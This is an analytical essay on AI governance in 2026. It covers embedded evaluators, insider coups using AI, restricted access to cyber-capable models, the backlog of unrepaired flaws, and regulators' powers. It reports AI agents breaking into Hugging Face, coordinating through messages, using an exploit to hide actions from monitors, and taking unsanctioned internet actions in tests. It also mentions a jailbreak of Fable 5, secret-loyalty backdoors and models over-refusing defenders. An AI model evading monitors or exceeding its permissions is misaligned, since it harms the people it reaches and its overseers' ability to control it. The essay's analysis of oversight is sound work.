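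OpenAI's version is narrower. An earlier pilot gave one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research access to its code, documents and some technical staff for three weeks. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the two groups had agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

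- Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months, as it explains in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control.
- METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and has a preliminary agreement to test the monitoring system again.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the company's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
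- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes.

Apollo's team may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. They cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently, but they may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that the field has no standards yet, and that it expects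 these relationships to deepen.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise. That conclusion seems right. The restriction on conversations matters most, because the main failure before the Hugging Face attack was that some staff knew things their leaders did not. An outsider could discover such a failure by talking to people nobody thought to put on a list. An employee who has to go through the company first may well keep quiet.

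Both companies describe rights to look, to report and, within limits, to publish, but none of these includes the power to stop a developer's work.

Suppose an embedded evaluator at Northmere, the invented developer from earlier, finds a serious flaw on Monday in a model due for release on Thursday. She can tell the head of product, who already has a reason to ignore her. She can also publish her report, but only after Northmere checks it for secrets, which takes three weeks. Publication may embarrass Northmere into behaving better next time, but it would come too late to affect Thursday's release.

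Giving an outside evaluator a veto could cause problems. Developers choose their own evaluators, and a developer bound by its evaluator's veto would be tempted to choose a timid one. An evaluator also loses nothing from a needless delay. Letting the evaluator hold a release for a limited time, say ten days, would avoid much of this. The board would hear both sides during that time and would have to give its decision in writing. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest putting an outsider's power to stop work into a contract first and into law later.

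### Could a few insiders seize power with AI?

A deliberate seizure of power would be worse than a mistake that nobody stops. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research group Forethought in April 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take control of a country, and that the leaders of an AI developer are among the people who might try.

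Davidson and colleagues argue that seizing power illegally has been hard because it requires soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and those people can refuse. If AI systems could do their work, that protection would disappear. The researchers describe three ways AI might enable such a seizure. Leaders could openly build AI workforces that are loyal to them personally. Insiders could train secret loyalties into models that other institutions, including armies, then adopt. Or a few people could keep the most powerful AI capabilities for themselves and use them to plan, persuade or hack at a level nobody else could match.

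The first premise, that AI can replace the people whose refusal now matters, isn't true yet. OpenAI's agents still fail at most research tasks that would take a person a day. Staff at an AI developer still have considerable leverage. When OpenAI's employees threatened to leave in 2023 unless Altman returned, the threat worked because the company could not replace them. That leverage shrinks as AI does more of the work, whether employees support an executive or oppose one.

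Exclusive access is closer to reality. Developers routinely use models internally that nobody outside the company can use, and Anthropic and OpenAI restrict their strongest cyber models to approved customers. But several companies hold models of similar strength, so an insider at one of them would probably face defenders with comparable tools. This protection would weaken if one developer pulled far ahead, for instance because its AI was speeding up its own improvement.

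An insider would also have to avoid detection, and this is where the events of 2026 most strongly support Davidson and colleagues. For weeks, OpenAI failed to connect the activity of hundreds of agents that were leaving messages on its systems. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood also found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors, though OpenAI says it has since patched its production safeguards. None of those agents had help from a person who knew where the monitors were, as an executive with privileged access would. In the worst case, the monitoring team would report to that executive.

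The last premise is that control of AI can turn into control of a state. A developer has no army, and even a model that writes brilliant plans needs someone to carry them out. Goemans and colleagues point out that a model becomes more dangerous when someone connects it to restricted assets such as classified data or military equipment. Governments hold most of these assets. A head of government who controls a strong model is therefore a more plausible threat than a chief executive acting alone, and an alliance between the two is more plausible still.

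Rules for the models themselves, such as Microsoft's draft rule against resisting correction or shutdown, only partly help. Such a rule is a sensible precaution against a model that pursues its own goals, but a model that accepts correction from whoever controls its training will also accept it from a rogue insider, who could retrain it to help with a coup. Somebody else in the company has to check whether the person correcting the model has the right to do so, because the model cannot tell.

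A takeover by insiders looks unlikely in 2026, mainly because the models still need so much human help. But the measures that Davidson and colleagues recommend are worth having even if their scenario seems far-fetched. A developer could log every use of its strongest internal models, require two people to approve any change to what a model is trained to value, and let outsiders search for hidden loyalties before an army or ministry adopts the model. Most of these measures would also help to catch ordinary mistakes and theft. They have to be in place early, because an executive who is already planning to misuse a model will not approve them.

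## Can a capability be held but not put to good use?

A developer can hold a powerful capability for months and get little good from it, because the useful result often depends on slower work by other people. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had used its models to find and report 5,087 security flaws in open-source software, of which maintainers had repaired 629 (Anthropic, 2026). This is a shortfall in deployment capacity, which stop authority cannot make up for.

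### Money and reorganisation

Armed forces faced this problem long before AI developers did. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) argued that to adopt a military innovation, a state needs both the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. He called this adoption-capacity theory.

The theory predicts that an expensive weapon that fits existing forces will spread mainly among rich states. A cheap method that requires an organisation to abandon its habits may spread first among young groups, which have few of them. Horowitz explained the spread of suicide bombing among terrorist groups this way. He used a group's age to measure its rigidity, but critics replied that size would be a better measure, so this part of the theory is less secure than the general idea.

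Aircraft carriers required both money and reorganisation. Britain commissioned the first carrier with a full-length flat deck in 1918, but by 1941 Japan and the United States were ahead in carrier warfare. For most of the intervening years, the Royal Air Force, not the navy, controlled the aircraft that flew from British carriers.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a country gains lasting power from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, by spreading it through many industries, and that inventing it first matters less. Diffusion capacity is a country's ability to spread technology in this way. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in synthetic dyes and other advanced chemicals, but the United States trained large numbers of mechanical engineers, who carried new machine tools into one industry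 after another. Ding's evidence concerns growth over decades, so it is less informative about security, where a few specialists with one strong model can matter within weeks.

Getting access to an AI capability is often easier than putting it to use. Suppose a water utility with two technicians gets access to a model that finds 300 flaws in its systems on the first day. Two hundred are in products that only the suppliers can change. The technicians can repair the other hundred themselves, but only by taking pumps out of service one at a time. The utility may still be working through the list a year later.

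### Why Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had trained a model called Claude Mythos Preview and would not release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

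Anthropic attributed these skills to the model's general ability to write and reason about code. Attackers could use them as easily as defenders could. In its *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May, Anthropic added that no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. It therefore gave defenders a head start.

Most of the evidence for Mythos Preview's abilities comes from Anthropic and its partners. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calls the project "a fantastic PR move" and denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 flaws while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as with an earlier Claude model. This supports Anthropic's claim of a large improvement but doesn't show how Mythos compares with rival models. The UK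 AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks, which is more relevant to Schneier's objection.

### How Anthropic chose the recipients

Anthropic named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other, unnamed organisations and promised up to $100 million in usage credits. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the selection criterion as the damage that a successful attack on an organisation's code could do. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

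This is a sensible way to ration access, because one repair in widely used software protects everyone who runs it. But Anthropic declined to name the 150 groups, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so nobody outside can check how it applied the criterion.

Some of the omissions were surprising. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American banks and power plants, had no access, although other government agencies did. Most European cyber agencies had had little contact with Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The programme had no Indian members at first. India's software industry body reportedly wrote to Anthropic that Indian companies maintain code used worldwide, and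 the June expansion included India, according to The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2 cybersecurity model* (2026). Anthropic may have planned to include India anyway.

Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* mentions reports that a group of unauthorised users gained access to Mythos within weeks of the announcement, despite the careful selection of who could use it.

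Anthropic has since moved from invitations to applications. In October, it set up three tiers of access, and security teams apply for the one that suits their work (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). At the end of November, it opened a successor, Mythos 5.2, to verified US public-sector teams.

### Finding flaws and repairing them

Between a model's discovery and a safer computer there are several steps, most of which people still do. Someone has to reproduce the flaw and confirm that it is real. Someone then has to write to the software's maintainers, who design and release a repair, known as a patch. Finally, users have to install the patch. Anthropic publishes counts for its scans of open-source software up to the release of a patch:

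| Step | Flaws by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude models flag a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms review it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirm that it is real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic or the firms report it to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledge the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers release a repair | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without an outside review, so not every report in a later row passed through the earlier ones. It says human review is the step that limits how fast it can disclose.

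The gap between flaws found and flaws repaired widened during the autumn. By late August, Anthropic had counted 26,153 possible flaws and 421 repairs. Over about the next ten weeks, its models flagged 11,813 more possible flaws and maintainers released 208 more repairs, a ratio of 57 to one. At about 21 repairs a week, maintainers would need roughly four years to clear the 4,458 unrepaired flaws they knew about. This estimate is rough because repairs lag behind reports, Anthropic probably misses some repairs, and maintainers will decide that some flaws do not need fixing.

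Many maintainers are volunteers who were already dealing with large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports. By May, some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to repair on average, so the maintainers' main difficulty is probably the number of flaws rather than the time each one takes.

Organisations that own their code fix flaws much faster. Companies using Claude Security, a scanning product that runs on a weaker model than Mythos, repaired more than 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks. These companies have paid staff and need nobody's permission to change their software.

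OpenAI's experience with the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used open-source operating system, may be another exception. The company spent $1.2 million on a search covering 948 possible flaws, or about $1,270 each. *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) relays two conflicting accounts of the outcome. One says the owners had patched everything OpenAI reported, while the other says OpenAI had prepared patches.

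No comparable first-hand repair figures exist for the private code of Anthropic's partners, where much of the searching took place. Some partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, but unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) points out that Anthropic has not published how serious the flaws were or how many the partners repaired. One partner, the consultancy Booz Allen, says a single analyst reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team several months, but that figure doesn't include the time needed for repairs.

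The open-source figures have problems too. Anthropic's August total was 421 repairs, but Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found only 202 in the company's public ledger of individual flaws. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. In 18 cases, somebody had repaired the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about security flaws, but anyone can repeat his comparison. *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic has since removed many duplicates from its totals.

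The backlog is therefore less dangerous than its size suggests, though Garrity's corrections do little to shorten the wait for repairs. The count of 629 may overstate the result, since it includes patches that many users have not yet installed. Releasing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, and a strong model lets them build an attack from it sooner. This puts users who install patches late in more danger than before.

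### OpenAI's limits on Astra

OpenAI, by contrast, sold GPT-6 Astra widely but restricted its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. According to Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (2026), the testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI would not name those organisations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in tests Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber help, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

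Ordinary customers therefore got the rest of Astra's abilities immediately, whereas Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from them entirely. The drawback is that safety depends on the model's refusals and the filters around it holding up against millions of users. Anthropic adopted the same design in June with the public Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5.

OpenAI said in September that it would widen defenders' access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for vetted security workers, but it has done so only in part. Under its current rules, Blue users get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra only if their organisation also has approval for Daybreak Red, a higher tier that individuals cannot apply for. On the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, users need Red itself to get fewer refusals. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) notes that OpenAI concedes GPT-6.2 is less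 useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. A defender without Red approval may therefore get less help from OpenAI's best model than from its predecessor.

### Wide access or narrow access

Narrow access to a capability can hinder defenders. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff tried to use Anthropic's models to respond. The models refused, apparently because defending against an attack looks much like carrying one out. The attacking agents had no such filters. Hugging Face turned to an open Chinese model instead.

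Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) also described high refusal rates for defenders across the leading models. Some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage to attackers who strip the guardrails from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. These researchers have an interest in getting more access, but OpenAI's limits do not affect those attackers.

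The repair backlog is the best argument against a public release in April. If maintainers cannot keep up with the flaws that Anthropic reports privately, a release would have let attackers search the same software before repairs existed. Defenders have to worry about every unrepaired flaw because an attacker needs only one.

Restriction can only delay the spread of the capability, though. In Washington Technology's *World needs to 'get ready' for more powerful AI, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026), Jack Clark of Anthropic predicted in April that other companies would have similar models within a few months, and that open-weight models from China would follow a year to a year and a half later. On that timeline, the head start would end between mid-2027 and early 2028. If maintainers kept fixing flaws at the autumn's rate, they would by then have fixed less than half of the ones they already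 know about.

Whether the restriction was worthwhile depends heavily on whether repair speeds up. Anthropic has given $4 million to open-source security organisations and, in August, promised another $35 million in Claude credits, partly to automate patching. Credits buy more work by the model, which is already plentiful, and may do little for volunteers who have to decide whether a patch is safe. Giving a larger share in cash would probably help more.

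Narrow access also lets a private firm choose which defenders get a capability. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security company with access can offer its customers something its excluded rivals can't. OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so it is choosing among its own potential customers, though it says that a purchase cannot guarantee access.

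A developer can reduce the trade-off by selling the model's results instead of access to the model. Since August, business customers have been able to scan their code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). They receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, and a person has to approve each patch. They cannot ask the model to write an attack. A dishonest customer could presumably submit someone else's open-source code to find flaws to exploit, so this arrangement still requires some vetting. But it can reach many more defenders than direct access can, and the developer has fewer decisions to make about individual applicants.

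Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body of companies and public agencies might eventually take over this kind of work. Such a body would have no product to sell to applicants, and it could publish its reasons for admitting or rejecting them.

### What ordinary firms get from AI

In businesses outside security, AI has also increased activity more than results. In a study that MIT Sloan summarised in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180 per cent and releases of finished software by 30 per cent, without a corresponding rise in downloads.

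If the first two figures applied to the same developers, each release would now take more than twice as much coding activity as before. "Up to" marks the largest effect, so the typical difference is probably smaller. Some of the extra code may also have made each release better, which a count of releases would miss. But the pattern fits the software company that He and colleagues studied, where review did not keep up with output. Writing code was only one of the tasks needed to turn an idea into a useful program. The flat downloads suggest that demand for new software is also limited.

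McKinsey's survey of August 2026 found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of respondents who reported any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37 per cent. The first figure covers only large firms, and the second comes from a yes-or-no answer that would not change if a firm's gain grew from 1 per cent to 10. Respondents may also struggle to separate AI's effect on earnings from other influences that year. Even so, the survey is evidence against the idea that a firm profits from AI soon after buying it.

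Neither source shows that the models cannot do more. Both are consistent with Horowitz's point that buying a technology is easier than reorganising around it, and with the possibility that some firms have bought agents they do not need.

### Is slow adoption a safeguard?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think slow adoption will give society time to adjust. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) distinguishes between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption by people and organisations. Electric motors took decades to transform factories because owners gained little until they redesigned the buildings and the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar path, especially where mistakes can kill. Early failures would occur while few people depended on the system, and regulators could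 learn from them.

They also oppose relying on restricted access to powerful models. They would rather make society resilient by strengthening many defenders, and they worry that keeping AI in a few hands concentrates power and creates single points of failure. The complaints about Mythos and Astra give this view some support.

The figures from McKinsey and from Demirer and colleagues suggest that they are right about the pace so far, but it may not last. A *Book Review* of Horowitz's work points out that innovations often spread along an S-shaped curve, with a slow start before a steep rise. Adoption could therefore be slow in 2026 and still be fast in 2028.

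A bigger difficulty is that a developer can use a model internally without waiting for anyone to adopt it. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview while keeping the model from the public. The Hugging Face attack came mostly from a model that OpenAI had never sold. In Horowitz's terms, a leading developer already has the money and an organisation used to working with agents, so it can put a new capability to work within days.

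A developer might also use its models internally to speed up its own research. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement, meaning it can help build better AI. Before widening the model's use among its staff, the company tested the model's behaviour, isolated its research systems more thoroughly and built a central monitor, called Control Room, that can halt the model's tasks. These precautions are useful, but they are the company's own. Slow adoption by hospitals, banks and ministries gives no protection at this stage, because the model is being used inside the company.

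Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably reply that even a developer needs other people to change anything outside the company. Anthropic had an exceptional model, plenty of money and a good cause, and it still depended on maintainers who had other work. Their reply holds for any goal that requires cooperation, but not for a break-in, because an intruder doesn't need a maintainer's consent.

Slow adoption also delays defences. A hospital is probably safer if it waits five years before letting an AI system prescribe drugs, but if it takes even five months to install a security patch, it is exposed throughout to anyone with a model that can find the flaw.

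## Can governments oversee, or hold, what the developers have built?

Governments can make AI developers answer questions, and a few can force a model off the market, but most lack the experts to judge when they should. The European Union gained broad powers in August 2026 and by early December had used them only to ask questions. The United States forced Anthropic to suspend its two strongest models in June, but the government's testing centre had little influence on the decision.

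### Power, staff, access and willingness

A government that wants to oversee a developer needs legal power over it, staff who understand the models, access to those models, and the willingness to act. A regulator that has legal power but no experts must take the developer's word for what a model can do. Experts who lack that power can only report what they find, like the tester at Northmere, the invented developer from earlier.

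| Body | Legal power | Staff and money | Access to models | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | None of its own | $10 million a year, plus a loan | Voluntary agreements | Nobody has to listen to it |
| UK AI Security Institute | None of its own | Roughly $80–90 million a year | Voluntary agreements | It cannot order anything |
| EU AI Office | Demand documents and access, require changes, fine | Over 140 staff, more than 40 in AI safety | By law since August 2026 | Few staff, untested powers |
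| Cyberspace Administration of China | Review services before public release | No comparable figure | Before public release | Rules do not cover purely internal use |

### The American testing centre

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because President Trump wants federal agencies to stop saying "artificial intelligence". ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the center's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts half of a two-year loan, which brings the total to $15 million, and puts the British institute's funding at almost six times that. Both ratios imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

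METR used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to investigate the Hugging Face attack. At that price, CAISI's $10 million would cover about 25 such investigations a year if none of it went to salaries.

Government salaries are already a problem. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told Congress that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A House bill would give the centre $20 million a year, but the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million.

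CAISI still has some very good people, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work on OpenAI's models. But in April the White House forced out CAISI's director, Collin Burns, four days into the job, after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post account in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

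By November CAISI's staff were informally reporting to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports a plan to move three senior officials there, which a White House official justified by citing poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told ABC News that politics could now distort the findings, while others expected CAISI to gain prominence and perhaps money. Being closer to the president could well help a body that decision-makers have mostly ignored, but officials can more easily bury a test result they dislike when CAISI publishes nothing.

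### A strong test team without powers

The UK AI Security Institute has no regulatory powers either, and it tests models because developers let it. Transformer found that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 listed several vulnerabilities that the institute had found and none from CAISI, though CAISI may have reported some privately. The British institute also has more influence within its own government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre.

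This arrangement works as long as developers find the tests useful. A developer that expected a damaging result could simply decline the next one.

The institute lost control of its own tests despite its expertise. In 122 test runs in July 2026, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, so at most about one run in six was affected. The count doesn't measure how serious the actions were, and agents probably misbehave more often in safety tests than in office work. But the institute had no launch date to meet and no product to sell, so commercial pressure can't explain the failure. A ministry with less expertise would probably find it harder to contain the same models.

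### What the EU has done with its powers

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, began enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain a model for evaluation, require a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

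The right to obtain a model matters because the Commission used to depend on developers to offer access. In spring 2026, OpenAI offered it access to a new model, but talks with Anthropic about Mythos moved more slowly, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes the Commission as saying it would secure access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began.

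The European Commission's AI Office has more than 140 staff, and over 40 of them work in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. It can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts. TecAdmin listed eight new models for November 2026, which would leave about five safety staff per model if they had no other work.

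The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The rest went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. On this account, most of the companies in the headlines received questions about transparency and copyright, which have little to do with dangerous capabilities.

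In the autumn the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their agents' break-ins. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but she still had no overall picture, partly because they did not always know what their agents were doing. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the questions also cover reports that new models are harder to monitor.

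Virkkunen's complaint exposes a limit that more legal power would not remove, which is that a developer can report only what it has noticed. OpenAI took nine days to recognise that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. A regulator that relies on such reports cannot respond until the developer notices the problem, unless it can inspect the developer's logs itself.

On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. Four months is fast for a regulator building its first case, and losing in court would be worse than waiting. But the length of tasks that models can handle also doubles in about four months.

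Any case would have to settle whether the AI Act covers the break-ins, because they happened during tests and the Act exempts some research activities. Bloomberg's sources think the Commission could treat the break-ins as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). A recall would not have helped, because most of the activity in the Hugging Face attack came from a model that OpenAI had never sold. The Act is also vague about how much a developer must reduce a risk, as Just Security points out, so a developer could contest an order to do more.

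The clearest rules carry the heaviest penalties. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to 7 per cent of turnover. A developer that mishandles the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack faces fines of less than half that percentage. Courts can tell fairly easily whether a company sells a banned app, but they have no comparable test for whether a developer took enough care.

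### China's review before release

China can stop a public launch more directly than the other three. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The review focuses on forbidden content, especially political content. Like the European exemption for research, it leaves out much of the activity that happens before a public launch, because it does not cover models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the Chinese public. The review also gives the government no way to retrieve a model once a Chinese developer has published its weights.

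The Communist Party's authority over companies matters as much as these rules. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the party is clearly in command and steers private firms towards government goals, even where the firms' interests differ. Such a government can intervene, but it may be quicker to stop a chatbot that embarrasses it than a risky model that its armed forces want.

### American state laws and the White House accord

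California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Both require developers to disclose information about their most capable models, but according to Just Security, neither lets a regulator halt a release or demand particular safeguards. Illinois will require audits from 2028. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, by then it could be more than nine times what it was in December 2026. Of the three laws, only California's was in force early enough to produce a penalty in 2026. Virkkunen said in November that several American states were investigating developers.

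At the federal level, Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies agreed to monitor their models internally, commission outside assessments and create independent board committees to receive the results, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). The accord is voluntary and only "morally binding", and the administration has not said how it will check compliance.

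OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised some of this, so the accord might change more at Google DeepMind. A new White House group, the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days to recommend further steps and will review how companies report breaches, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

### The 18-day suspension of Claude Fable 5

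Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using them. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

The controls led to the suspension, but they did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off every customer because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic could have kept serving Americans by verifying users' identities, but that would have meant collecting documents from a very large number of people. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after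 18 days. General access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic says all eight other models it tested, including some much weaker ones, could write the same exploit, though it had an obvious interest in that finding. Anthropic also says CAISI's researchers judged its safeguards extraordinarily strong, but CAISI had stopped publishing, so outsiders have only Anthropic's word for this.

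The government had a reasonable case for acting before anyone was harmed, since a model that helps attackers can do damage quickly, but its procedure is harder to defend. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the government's letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. CAISI appears to have tested the model days before the order, but Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

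Anthropic responded with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help with tests, and computing power to run them. The order thus gave the government better access than before, although an examiner that relies on a developer's computing power is not fully independent of that developer.

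OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Sam Altman accepted extensive safety tests but objected to "the government picking the customers". Export controls are poorly suited to the problems that caused the summer's break-ins, because they restrict who may use a model but cannot make a developer watch its agents more closely.

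### A supplier the Pentagon punished and needed

The June order is harder to interpret because Anthropic and the Pentagon had already quarreled, in late 2025 and early 2026, over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk while American forces were using Claude in operations in Iran. Segal sees this as an apparent attempt to punish the company and intimidate others.

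Using Claude in a war was reckless if it was a serious security risk, and if it was not, the designation was mainly a way to apply pressure. The Pentagon might have believed in the risk and needed time to find a replacement, but that would also show how much it depended on Anthropic. The Pentagon could use Claude but did not hold the capability itself, and Anthropic objected to some of the uses.

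An administration that has already punished a company will struggle to convince people that its next order is about safety. Anthropic itself wants the government to have legal power to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process based on technical facts. Published criteria would protect developers from retaliation and the government from accusations of it.

### How long control of nuclear weapons took

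The United States also held nuclear weapons before it had institutions to govern them. It bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 under a military order that let commanders drop more bombs as soon as the bombs were ready. It was only on 10 August, the day after the Nagasaki bombing, that General George Marshall barred the use of the next one on Japan without the president's express authority.

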